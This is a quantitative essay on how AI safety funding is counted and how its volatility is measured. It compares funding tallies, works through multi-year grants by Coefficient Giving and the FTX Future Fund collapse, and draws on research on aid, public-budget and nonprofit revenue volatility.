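Most of the table's apparent fivefold increase in AI safety funding between 2024 and 2025, from $111 million to $566 million, comes from changes in what the estimators counted. Longview, Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund add $115 million to the 2025 total, but McAleese's tally for 2024 lists none of them. A quarter of his tally came from sources that are not in Manifund's table, such as the National Science Foundation and a one-time OpenAI grant program.

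Coefficient Giving accounts for the largest part of the jump. McAleese counted $63.6 million for 2024 and Manifund counted $409 million for 2025, 6.4 times as much. Coefficient Giving has published figures for both years using one definition, $168 million and $351 million. These make it possible to split the apparent increase into three steps:

**63.6 → 168 (× 2.64): from McAleese's 2024 count to Coefficient's own**

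**168 → 351 (× 2.09): growth from 2024 to 2025 on Coefficient's definition**

**351 → 409 (× 1.17): from Coefficient's own 2025 count to Manifund's**

Multiplying the three factors gives 6.4. Only the middle one measures growth, a rough doubling of Coefficient's AI safety funding. The remaining factor of about three comes from the change of definition and source.

The first step probably has more than one cause. Coefficient includes security and field-building, while McAleese may have counted a narrower category. That is easy to do, since Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the 2025 grant to BlueDot Impact under "Global Catastrophic Risks" rather than "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". McAleese also updated his post in January 2025, before Coefficient would normally have published all its grants from late 2024, so part of the gap may come from missing grants rather than a different definition.

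The foundation's overall budget is a useful check. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says its total giving rose by over 50 percent in 2025, and Manifund puts that year's total at over $1 billion, so giving across all causes rose by roughly $330 million, or somewhat more. If AI safety funding had gone from $63.6 million to $409 million, it would have made up about all of that increase, at a foundation that funds a dozen causes. A rise of $183 million, from $168 million to $351 million, is much easier to believe.

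No published 2024 total is comparable to Manifund's $409 million for 2025. If the total from the two fund pages exceeded Coefficient's own count by the same proportion in both years, the 2024 figure would be about $196 million. This estimate is rough because the proportion could have changed. Filtering the same two grant lists by 2024, as Manifund did for 2025, would give the actual figure.

Combining unlike estimates in one series can also reverse the pattern of growth. If an analyst uses $63.6 million for 2024, $409 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026, funding grows 6.4-fold and then 2.4-fold, so growth slows sharply. On Coefficient's own figures, funding grows 2.1-fold and then, if the forecast holds, at least 2.8-fold, so growth speeds up. The gap between the two growth rates is also much larger in the combined series, which would make funding look far more volatile than it was.

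The simplest way to avoid this is to follow a fixed group of funders and use the same source for each one every year. Coefficient's own count, SFF's chart and the LTFF's total grants add up to about $214 million in 2024 and $387 million in 2025, a rise of 81 percent. This group leaves out many funders, and SFF's chart includes some work outside AI safety. But 81 percent is a much better estimate of growth among major funders than the 409 percent that comes from comparing McAleese's total with Manifund's.

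### A forecast for 2024 and the later count

A reader commenting on McAleese's post guessed how much each source would give in 2024. The guesses add up to $189 million, though the reader first wrote $169 million before someone checked the sum. McAleese later posted his tally of $111.2 million in the same thread.

| Source | Reader's guess | McAleese's tally |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
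| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| Jaan Tallinn or SFF | 20 | 13.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 |
| LTFF | 2 | 4 |
| AI companies, a UK government taskforce and small donors | 52 | Not counted |
| OpenAI grants, the AI Safety Fund and other small sources | Not counted | 15.4 |
| **Total** | **189** | **111.2** |

For the five sources that both lists include, the reader expected $137 million and McAleese found $95.8 million, so the guess was 43 percent too high. Across all sources the guess looks 70 percent too high, but nearly half of that gap arises because the two lists count different sources.

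Most of the remaining error comes from the Future of Life Institute. The reader assumed that the institute could convert its cryptocurrency gift into $300 million and would spend it evenly over ten years, or $30 million a year. The same reader doubted that the institute would give that much in 2024, and McAleese's estimate was $5 million. The even split was a poor guide to spending in any particular year.

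The reader's guess of $80 million for Open Philanthropy was higher than McAleese's figure of $63.6 million, but less than half of the $168 million that the foundation, now called Coefficient, later reported. Using the later figure in McAleese's tally raises the 2024 total to about $216 million, which makes the reader's guess of $189 million for the total 12 percent too low. The reader probably had a narrower definition in mind than Coefficient's, so it's hard to say how accurate the guess was.

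The LTFF's 2024 plan is easier to judge because the plan and the result both cover all of the fund's grants. According to McAleese, the fund planned to spend $8.4 million. He later counted $5.4 million, about a third less.

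## Which year a grant belongs to

Two analysts can agree on every grant in a list and still get different yearly totals, because many grants cover several years. Counting each grant in full in the year of the award gives an award-date series. Dividing each grant over the years it covers gives a spread series. The simplest way to spread a grant is in equal yearly shares, starting with the year of the award:

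**Spread total for a year = sum of (amount ÷ number of years) for all grants running that year**

Take an invented funder that gives $5 million in one-year grants every year. In year 1 it also makes an $11 million grant for five years, which it doesn't renew. The totals, in millions of dollars, are:

| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-date | 16 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
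| Spread | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5 |

The award-date series falls by 69 percent in year 2 only because of how grants are dated; grantees have as much to spend as the year before. In year 6, grantees have 31 percent less to spend because the long grant has run out, but the award-date series stays flat.

The award-date series shows what the funder decided and when, which helps people applying for new grants. The spread series approximates what grantees can spend, so it better indicates whether they can keep paying their staff.

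Spreading each grant over the years it covers also requires older data. To calculate the total for 2023, an analyst has to include five-year grants made as early as 2019. Leaving out older grants makes the first few years of the series too low, so funding appears to grow more than it did.

### Large grants in both series

According to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy's yearly totals seem to vary a lot because it often makes large multi-year grants, such as the $11 million, five-year grant in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the amount as $11,955,246, after an update in April 2024.

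CHAI already had funding from the same source. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5,555,550 over five years, awarded in August 2016. A supplement of $200,000 over two years followed in November 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Together, the three grants give these totals in millions of dollars:

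| Year | Award-date | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.56 | 1.11 |
| 2017 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2019 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 2021 | 11.96 | 2.39 |
| 2022–2025, each year | 0 | 2.39 |

Counting each grant in the year it was awarded makes CHAI's support jump from nothing to $12 million and back to nothing. Spreading each grant over the years it covers leaves one large change, a doubling in 2021, and probably describes the center's budget much better.

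Good Ventures records a three-year grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot Impact. Spreading it evenly leaves $8.5 million in 2025 and moves $17.1 million into 2026 and 2027. The $30 million that FAR.AI secured in 2025 should also be spread. Most of it is probably a single three-year grant of $28,675,000, or about $9.6 million a year, listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*.

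Redwood Research's grants are harder to assign to years because the term of one is unknown. The two-year grant of more than $70 million that Coefficient Giving announced in 2026 comes to at least $35 million a year. But TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient had already awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025. It gives no term for that grant, so the two may overlap. The table shows how much the unknown term matters, in millions of dollars, assuming the newer grant is exactly $70 million.

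| Treatment of the 2025 grant | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grants by award date | 36.6 | 70.0 | 0 |
| Spread, 2025 grant lasts one year | 36.6 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Spread, 2025 grant lasts two years | 18.3 | 53.3 | 35.0 |
| Spread, 2025 grant lasts three years | 12.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

Redwood's funding from Coefficient either stays almost flat or nearly quadruples from 2025 to 2026, depending on how long a grant runs, which an outsider has to guess.

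Resolution's $160 million grant is hard to assign to particular years for two reasons. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives no term, and it gives only $108 million as a base amount. The other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution's launch post set a hiring goal equivalent to 40 to 80 full-time staff "two years from now", but the grant could last longer.

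| Amount counted | Award-date, 2026 | Spread over two years | Spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | $108m | $54m a year | $36m a year |
| Base and conditional money | $160m | $80m a year | $53m a year |

Resolution's contribution to the 2026 total could therefore be anywhere from $36 million to $160 million. Even $36 million may be more than Resolution spends that year, because it announced the grant in July and was still hiring.

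These choices matter more in 2026 than they used to. Coefficient Giving says that most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million it has ever made date from 2026. If the foundation makes fewer such grants in 2027, its total by award date could fall while its grantees' budgets are still growing.

### Yearly or monthly shares

Equal yearly shares are a simplification, but at least one recent grant seems to fit them. Coefficient announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that amount. This looks like the first of three yearly payments, though Epoch doesn't describe it that way.

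Epoch can't sensibly spend a year's money between October and December, so an analyst estimating spending might divide the grant by month instead, which would put only about $5.7 million in 2026. Monthly shares are probably closer to the spending, although yearly shares are closer to the payments in this case.

Splitting grants into yearly or monthly shares can reverse the direction of change for a single grantee. If Redwood's 2025 grant lasts two years, Redwood's funding falls from $53 million in 2026 to $35 million in 2027 using yearly shares. Using monthly shares, it rises from about $30 million to $50 million, assuming the newer grant began in September 2026.

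Monthly shares require a start date, though, and grant records usually give only the award date. CHAI's renewal came seven months before its first five-year grant was due to end. Counting both grants in those months would assign $3.1 million to 2021 and show a 23 percent fall in 2022. If the new money started when the old money ran out, that fall is only a result of the double counting. Yearly shares are the safer default for a field total because analysts can apply them to every grant in the same way.

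### When the term is unpublished

Only some grant descriptions include a term. Open Philanthropy, for example, lists a two-year term for a $1.72 million grant to the University of Maryland but no term for a $180,000 grant to a summer program for high school students.

Grants with published terms suggest a default length for those without. Among Coefficient's grants of $10 million or more from 2025 and 2026, those to BlueDot, FAR.AI and Epoch all run for three years. So does a $10 million gift to the research institute RAND, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026). Redwood's 2026 grant runs for two years, as does $11.5 million for a policy think tank in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Smaller grants tend to be shorter. *Request for Proposals*, a listing for Coefficient's AI governance program, gives a typical range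 of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years.

A workable rule based on these examples is:

1. Use the term in the funder's record or the grantee's announcement.
2. If neither gives one, assume one year for grants under $1 million, two years for grants from $1 million to $10 million, and three years for anything larger.
3. Leave out conditional money until the grantee meets the conditions.
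4. Repeat the calculation with every assumed term one year shorter (but never below one year) and one year longer, and report the range.

The cutoffs are a judgment based on a handful of grants, and some grant lengths fall well outside them. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10.7 million for 18 months in 2022, half the length the rule assigns. CHAI's $12 million grant lasted five years.

Funders sometimes add money to grants that are still running, so a grantee's next grant doesn't always mark the end of its previous one. Ending each grant when the same grantee receives its next one would avoid guessing, but CHAI's $200,000 supplement in 2019 would then have cut its first five-year grant to about three years.

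### How spreading hides a cut

The main weakness of spreading is that it can hide a real cut. If every grant lasts three years, the spread total is the average of the last three years' awards. The change from one year to the next is then:

**Change in spread total = (this year's awards − awards three years ago) ÷ 3**

Suppose a funder has awarded $30 million every year and then stops completely. The award-date series drops from $30 million to zero at once, while the spread series falls to $20 million, then $10 million, then zero. If the grants last three years, the spread series accurately shows the funding available to existing grantees, but new applicants get nothing as soon as the awards stop.

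If the three-year term was only a guess and the grants lasted one year, existing grantees also have no grant money left in the first year of the stop. The spread series still shows $20 million for that year, all of it a result of the guess. Repeating the calculation with shorter terms can reveal the problem, but an analyst who reports only the three-year default would miss most of the cut.

Coefficient's existing grants to BlueDot, FAR.AI, RAND, Epoch and Redwood would have a similar effect in 2027, since their shares for that year already come to about $79 million. If Coefficient awarded nothing in 2027, its award-date total would be zero, but its spread total would be at least $79 million.

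An award-date series can also hide cuts if the funder changes an old record. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists a grant of about $4,977,548 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* shows a later version of the record, with a grant of $2,468,511 and a note that the amount changed in February 2025. The change lowers the 2024 total, so a cut made in 2025 makes growth that year look faster.

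The note gives no reason for the change. BlueDot may not have lost funding overall, since it received the much larger three-year grant the same year. If that grant replaced part of the old one, using the original 2024 amount would count some of the money twice.

### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund caused a sudden loss of funding, but it is hard to say how much money disappeared. The fund started in February 2022, nine months before FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it donated about $20 million to AI safety projects by June and about $32 million by August. The August figure comes from the fund's grant list, so it measures commitments better than payments. McAleese warns that it could be too high if the fund never fulfilled many of the grants.

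The choice of series matters. For example, a hypothetical fund commits $40 million in 2022 and pays $34 million before it collapses. In 2023, recipients return $5 million to the bankruptcy estate.

| Series | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $40m | 0 |
| Payments | $34m | 0 |
| Net of recovery, counted in the year of return | $34m | −$5m |
| Net of recovery, subtracted from the original year | $29m | 0 |

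Subtracting returned money from 2022 shows how much of that year's funding recipients kept. Counting it in 2023 shows when they lost the money, which is more useful for understanding their budgets. The 2023 total is then negative because recipients sent money back while the fund gave nothing.

For the real fund, a commitment series would show at least $32 million for AI safety in 2022 and zero in 2023. A payment series would also show zero in 2023, and its 2022 figure would be no higher than total commitments that year. Subtracting any money that recipients returned would either lower the 2022 figure or make the 2023 figure negative. The net figures are unknown because McAleese doesn't estimate how much recipients finally returned and the archived grant list can't show it.

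McAleese's total, which stops at August 1, is a rough substitute. It leaves out any later money that recipients kept, but includes earlier grants that the fund may never have fully paid. A few large grants could determine which error is bigger. One $5 million grant, to the research group Ought for a tool called Elicit, makes up nearly a sixth of the $32 million.

The usual rule for spreading grants doesn't work for this fund. If it paid a three-year grant in full in the spring of 2022, the recipient could still use the money in 2023 and 2024, but if it paid in yearly installments, only the first one arrived. An analyst who doesn't know which happened can count the whole $32 million in 2022, then repeat the calculation with only the $20 million granted by June, which had the most time to reach recipients before the collapse. Either way, the fund's contribution drops to zero in 2023. Spreading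 its grants over their original terms would understate that drop by counting installments that may never have arrived.

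## Formulas for volatility and how they disagree

Two analysts who agree on every yearly total can still disagree about which funder is more volatile if they use different formulas. In an invented example, funder A gives $10 million, $15 million, $22.5 million and $33.75 million over four years, growing by exactly 50 percent a year. Funder B, the alternating funder from earlier, gives $20 million, $10 million, $20 million and $10 million.

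The table applies six measures to both. In the formulas, x is a year's total, r is a log change (the natural logarithm of this year's total divided by last year's), Σ means "add up over all years", and n is the number of yearly changes, here three.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of x ÷ average x | How widely do the totals vary around their average? | 0.51 | 0.38 |
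| Volatility (standard deviation of log changes) | √[Σ(r − average r)² ÷ (n − 1)] | How much does growth vary from year to year? | 0 | 0.80 |
| Deviation from a fitted trend | √[Σ(ln x − trend)² ÷ (n − 1)] | How far do the totals stray from a path of steady growth? | 0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute change | Average size of r, ignoring its sign | How big is the usual yearly change? | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Downside deviation | √[Σ(r² in years when the total fell) ÷ n] | How severe are the falls? | 0 | 0.57 |
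| Largest fall from a previous peak | Largest value of 1 − (x ÷ highest earlier total) | How much did funding lose at worst? | 0% | 50% |

Only the coefficient of variation ranks A as more volatile. It suits quantities that fluctuate around a fixed level, but for a growing total it mostly measures growth. If A kept growing at the same rate for four more years, its coefficient would rise from 0.51 to 0.91.

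Log changes avoid this problem because the formula subtracts average growth. They also treat rises and falls alike. A doubling is +0.69 and a halving is −0.69, so the two cancel out, whereas the percentage changes are +100% and −50%. A volatility of 0.40 means that in a typical year the total is about 1.5 times or two thirds of what average growth would have produced.

Researchers who study foreign aid remove steady growth from volatility measures because governments can plan for it. Devpolicy Blog (2021), for example, describes a study of aid to Pacific countries that left out slow change for this reason. The same argument applies to a research field whose funding has grown for a decade.

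The fitted trend in the table is a straight line through the logarithms of the totals. A single bad year counts once as a deviation from that line but twice in the log changes, as a fall and then a recovery, so B's volatility is 0.44 on the trend measure and 0.80 on log changes. The trend measure works well if funding tends to return to its trend. But if a funder halves its budget for good, the cut appears only once in the log changes, while a straight line through the whole period fits badly for years before and after the cut.

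The table's formula for downside deviation measures each fall from zero and counts rises as zero. An analyst who instead took the standard deviation of B's two falls around their own average would get zero, because the falls are identical.

### Where log changes mislead

Zero has no logarithm, so a funding series that is zero in some year has no log change for that year or the next. This rarely matters for the whole field, but it does for single grantees. The award-date series for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, contains seven zeros in ten years.

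A common workaround is to add a small constant to every total, but the result then depends on the constant. If a funder goes from $5 million to nothing, adding $1 to both totals gives a log change of −15.4, and adding $1 million gives −1.8. It is better to report the closure separately, or to calculate volatility only for a group of funders whose combined total never reaches zero.

Very small first-year totals cause a similar distortion. Suppose a new fund gives $0.1 million in its first year, then $5 million, $5.5 million and $6 million. Its volatility is 2.21, almost all of it from the first change. Without the first year, its volatility is less than 0.01. Leaving out start-up years is reasonable, but the analyst should set the cutoff (say, the first year above $5 million) before seeing how it affects the result.

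Volatility also counts an increase the same as a cut. A funder that gives $10 million, $10 million, $20 million and $20 million scores 0.40, and so does one that gives the same amounts in reverse order. Grantees would much prefer the first, and downside deviation distinguishes the two, giving 0 for the rising funder and 0.40 for the shrinking one. Even a smooth slowdown in growth raises volatility. Totals of 10, 30, 60 and 90 never fall, yet they score 0.35 because growth slows from 200 percent to 50 percent. A young field's growth is likely to slow like this at some point.

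Volatility does not depend on the order of the changes. The series 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 and the series 10, 20, 10, 20, 10 both contain two doublings and two halvings, so both have a volatility of 0.80. But the first falls 75 percent from its peak, while the second falls 50 percent. A lab deciding how much money to keep in reserve needs to know the largest fall as well as the volatility.

### Foreign aid: the effect of scale

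Governments in poor countries often depend both on their own taxes and on aid from donors who can change their minds. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Bulíř and Hamann (2003), in *Aid Volatility*, asked which of the two is more volatile, using data on 72 countries from 1975 to 1997. They removed the trend from each series and compared what was left:

**Φ = variance of detrended aid ÷ variance of detrended domestic revenue**

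A Φ above 1 means that aid is more volatile. Bulíř and Hamann (2007), in *Volatility of Development Aid*, repeated the exercise for 76 countries up to 2003, this time taking logarithms first. Both papers tried two ways of expressing the money:

| Version | Average Φ | Median Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, without logs, percent of GDP | 3.94 | 1.10 |
| 2003, without logs, US dollars per person | 1.33 | 0.36 |
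| 2007, with logs, percent of GDP | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| 2007, with logs, US dollars per person | 5.4 | 2.5 |

Without logs, aid per person was less volatile than revenue in 49 of the 72 countries, but with logs it was more volatile in 60 of 76. The average rose from 3.94 to 14.2, which isn't a small difference, although the 2007 paper calls the differences from the earlier results small and attributes them to the logs and a slightly larger, revised dataset. As the paper explains, revenue is usually larger than aid, so without logs the same percentage swing produces a larger variance in revenue and makes aid look steadier than it is. Comparing a small private field with a large federal agency in dollars would likewise make the private field look steadier than it is.

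Both papers removed trends with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a trend that can bend. For a series y, it chooses the trend values τ that minimize:

**Σ(y − τ)² + λ × Σ(change in the slope of τ)²**

The first term keeps the trend close to the data and the second keeps it smooth. A large λ makes the trend almost a straight line, while a small one lets it follow the data so closely that even a slump of several years can be counted as part of the trend. Bulíř and Hamann set λ at 7.

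Removing the trend mattered more than the method used to remove it. According to Bulíř and Hamann, the only earlier study to find aid less volatile than tax revenue, by Collier in 1999, was also the only one that left the trend in. The differences between methods that remove it were modest. Raising λ to 100 lowered the average Φ from 14.2 to 11.5, and using yearly changes in the logs, as in the table of measures, gave 11.2.

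The filter is a poor choice for AI safety funding because the series is so short. Trend estimates are least reliable at both ends of a series, and Bulíř and Hamann checked for this by dropping two years from each end of their sample. Doing the same with nine yearly totals would leave five, while taking log changes would leave eight.

Hudson and Mosley (2007), in *Aid Volatility, Policy and Development*, challenged the 2003 paper's claim that aid's relative volatility was highest in the countries that depended on it most. They used the same 76 countries, years and filter as the 2007 update, but first divided each series by its average. Relative volatility then fell as dependence on aid rose. The 2007 update had found a similar pattern after switching to logs. Average Φ was 21.9 where aid was less than a quarter of revenue and 4.8 where it was more than half. As with funders A and B, removing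 the effect of scale reversed the ranking.

Hudson and Mosley also found aid more volatile than revenue, with a median ratio of 1.79 in constant dollars. This is a ratio of standard deviations, whereas the Bulíř and Hamann figure they print next to it, 2.5, is a ratio of variances. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, so Hudson and Mosley found slightly higher relative volatility than Bulíř and Hamann, although the printed figures make it look lower.

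They also objected to averaging ratios. If aid is half as volatile as revenue in one country and twice as volatile in another, the average ratio is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that aid is more volatile overall. The median is safer with many countries, and averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives the right answer even with two.

When a series grows, dividing by its long-run average gives too much weight to later years, because the same percentage change is a larger dollar amount in those years. This may explain part of Hudson and Mosley's finding that aid became more volatile over time. The increase was strong in constant dollars but statistically insignificant when they measured aid as a share of GDP. They also found that upward and downward swings in aid had different effects on economic growth, which supports looking at falls separately.

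### Public budgets: many small changes and a few huge ones

Political scientists have studied budget changes by pooling them across programs and years. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner started this work with a chart of US federal spending by category. *Explaining Punctuations* updates the chart to cover 1947 to 2009, using the Office of Management and Budget's spending subfunctions. Most yearly changes are very small, a few are enormous, and moderate changes are rarer than in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

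Statisticians measure this pattern with kurtosis:

**Kurtosis = average of (change − average change)⁴ ÷ (variance)²**

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and distributions with heavier tails, meaning more extreme values, have a higher kurtosis. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same general shape in several Western countries, with differences that matched the countries' formal political institutions. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* notes that pooling percentage changes lets researchers cover an entire budget rather than a few policy areas. However, the pooled chart doesn't show how volatile any one program is.

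The exact shape of the tails is less certain. Some researchers argue that budget changes follow a power law, in which the chance of a change larger than a given size is inversely proportional to a fixed power of that size. A power law makes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that such charts can mislead, and Jones had helped propose the general law. Even if another formula fits the tails better, large changes would still be too common for a normal distribution.

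Heavy tails make volatility depend on whether the record includes a rare, large change. Suppose a program's budget alternately rises and falls by 2 percent for ten years, giving a volatility of 0.02. If one of those cuts had instead halved the budget, volatility would be 0.22, while the mean absolute change would rise only from 0.02 to 0.09. Reporting both numbers helps readers tell whether a program's budget swings every year or had one very bad year.

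A decade of low volatility is weak evidence that a budget is safe from sharp cuts, because a program that Congress has never cut sharply will have low measured volatility until the first such cut.

### Nonprofit revenue

Studies of nonprofits are closer to an AI safety lab's situation because they track individual organizations' revenue. Denison, Yan and Butler (2019), in *Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue*, used tax returns from about 104,700 US nonprofits for 1998 to 2003. They calculated the standard deviation of each organization's yearly percentage changes in inflation-adjusted revenue. The average was 0.42, so swings of about 40 percent are not unusual for a nonprofit.

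In the same study, organizations that relied more on donations had more volatile revenue than those that relied on government grants, and organizations that relied on fees had less volatile revenue. A shift of ten percentage points from government grants to donations was associated with a standard deviation about 0.03 higher, which is small compared with the average of 0.42. All the study's variables together explained only 9 percent of the variation between organizations, so the study gives weak support to the idea that private money is less steady than public money.

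Denison and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between average growth and volatility, which they interpreted as a trade-off between risk and return. Part of the correlation probably comes from measuring growth in percentages. Revenue can rise by any percentage but can't fall by more than 100, so organizations with erratic revenue will tend to show high average growth. For example, an organization whose revenue goes from $10 million to $20 million and back has changes of +100 and −50 percent, an average of 25 percent, although its revenue ended where it began. Using log changes, its average growth would be zero.

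The sample also leaves out organizations that collapsed, because Denison and colleagues dropped every nonprofit with a missing year and trimmed the most extreme 1 percent of results. These steps are sensible for a regression, but they remove some of the cases that matter most to a grantee worried about losing its funding.

Choi (2025), in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, measured volatility as the percentage gap between the logarithm of an organization's revenue and its fitted trend, for 10,661 nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. The average gap was 0.99 percent before the 2008 recession and 1.22 percent during it. These numbers look small next to 0.42 because they are percentages of a logarithm. For an organization that expects $30 million, 1 percent of the logarithm is 0.17, which corresponds to revenue about 19 percent above or 16 percent below what it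 expected.

Zeros also affected this comparison. Three organizations with one or two years of no revenue raised the largest gap in the data from 43 percent to 100 percent. Choi kept them after finding that they barely affected the main results. This is reasonable with more than 10,000 organizations, but one such case among ten AI safety funders could largely determine the result.

Researchers disagree about whether several sources of income make a nonprofit's revenue steadier. Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that they do, particularly for organizations that rely equally on earned income, investments and contributions. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility*, which used a new measure of volatility, concluded that nobody should take the effect for granted. Choi found the effect before the recession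 but not during or after. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversification harmed financial health, a broader outcome than volatility, in a sample of 11,335 emergency nonprofits.

### When another donor makes the total steadier

The arithmetic of sums explains how diversification could help in some periods and not in others. For a total made up of several funders:

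**Variance of the total's growth = Σ w²σ² + 2 × Σ (w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂ for each pair of funders)**

Here w is a funder's share of the previous year's total, σ is the funder's volatility, and ρ is the correlation between two funders' changes, from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) to +1 (they always move together). The formula is exact for percentage changes with fixed shares and a good approximation for log changes that aren't too large.

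Suppose an existing donor has a volatility of 0.30 and a new donor has a volatility of 0.60. The table gives the volatility of the two together.

| Correlation | New donor supplies 20% | New donor supplies 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

If the donors are independent, a new donor twice as erratic as the old one still makes the total steadier, as long as it supplies less than 40 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, any share makes the total more volatile. For a donor with a small share, the rule is:

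**A new donor steadies the total if ρ < existing donor's volatility ÷ new donor's volatility**

In this example the limit is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.5. A new donor who is no more volatile than the old one helps unless the two are perfectly correlated.

The correlation therefore matters as much as the number of donors. If two donors hold similar technology shares, a fall in the market could make both give less at once. If one donor gives more when the other gives less, the correlation is negative and the total is steadier than either. Choi attributes the recession result to income sources becoming more correlated in a crisis, an idea taken from portfolio theory. If so, diversification would help least during a crisis, which is when organizations most need it.

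Bulíř and Hamann point out that total aid can also be volatile even when each type of aid is fairly steady, if the types move together. Denison and colleagues leave out how funding sources move together when they treat an organization's total volatility as the weighted average of its sources' volatilities, which is correct only if the correlation is 1. In the example with a 20 percent share, the weighted average is 0.36, the highest value in the column.

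The formula squares each funder's share, so one very large funder dominates the result. In the fixed group of Coefficient Giving, SFF and LTFF, Coefficient supplied about 90% of the 2025 total. Its share squared is about 0.8, while the others' combined share squared is below 0.01. Unless the other two funders' giving varies far more from year to year, the group's volatility will be close to Coefficient's own.

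The formula describes donors who are already giving. A new donor's arrival makes funding jump, because someone who supplies 20 percent of the new total has raised the total by 25 percent. That first year belongs in a history of what the field received, but an analyst who wants to know whether the donor will steady future funding should leave it out.

### How little a short series proves

Even with perfect data, a few yearly changes say little about a funder's underlying volatility. The usual 95 percent interval comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how much a measured variance differs from the true one by chance. For a measured volatility s:

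**Lower limit = s × √[(n − 1) ÷ upper chi-squared value]**

**Upper limit = s × √[(n − 1) ÷ lower chi-squared value]**

With eight yearly changes, which require nine yearly totals, the chi-squared values are 16.01 and 1.69. A measured volatility of 0.40 then has an interval of 0.26 to 0.81. If the true volatility is 0.26, the total typically lands within about 30 percent of what average growth would predict. If it is 0.81, the total is typically more than double that prediction or less than half of it.

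| Yearly changes | Interval if measured volatility is 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 to 2.51 |
| 8 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.30 to 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.33 to 0.50 |

Volatility calculated from three or four yearly totals is close to meaningless, and most AI safety funders have a short record. Monthly data wouldn't solve the problem, because grants arrive in rounds and monthly totals mostly reflect when funders make decisions.

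Comparing two series is harder than measuring one. The standard test is an F-test, which Bulíř and Hamann also used. With eight changes in each series, one measured volatility must be about 2.2 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. If private funding scored 0.40, a federal program would have to score below 0.18 to be significantly less volatile. A longer federal series would help somewhat, but the short private one would still limit the comparison.

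These calculations assume that the changes are independent and normally distributed, and funding data probably violate both assumptions. A large multi-year grant counted in its award year makes that year's total jump and the next year's fall back, so the changes aren't independent. Heavy tails, like those in public budgets, make the interval too narrow. A donor whose giving rises by about 5 percent a year for eight years will have a low measured volatility and a narrow interval, but may still stop giving in the ninth year.

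## Private gifts and laboratory spending missing from the record

Volatility formulas can only use recorded funding, and there are few records of private gifts or of what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Recipients' accounts show part of the private money, usually about a year late. Companies rarely disclose their safety staff spending, so outsiders have to estimate it from staff numbers and salaries.

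### Donors and advisers that publish little

An anonymous gift becomes visible only if the recipient mentions it, and the mention can later disappear. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, its tentative list of funders included two anonymous donors, one giving at least $3 million and the other at least $2 million. According to Manifund, the site no longer mentioned either donor by November.

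Other donors use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The charity reports those grants under its own name, so its tax return doesn't show which donor recommended which grant. Years can pass between the deposit and the grant, so counting the deposit could put the money in the wrong year.

Longview Philanthropy is a philanthropic adviser that directs other people's money, mainly by recommending grants for wealthy donors to make. According to Manifund, a staff member wrote that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. A later job posting gave a figure of over $75 million, but for all causes. "More than twice" means a log change of at least 0.69 but sets no upper limit, so it isn't enough to calculate Longview's volatility.

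Manifund puts Macroscopic's giving at $30 million in 2025. The foundation's grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, so a single $15 million grant would equal half the year's total.

Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and publishes no totals on its site. According to an August 2026 job posting, the source of Manifund's figures, Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million so far that year, planned to reach about $100 million by December, and aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027. If it raises money in one year and grants it in the next, that $100 million could count toward either year.

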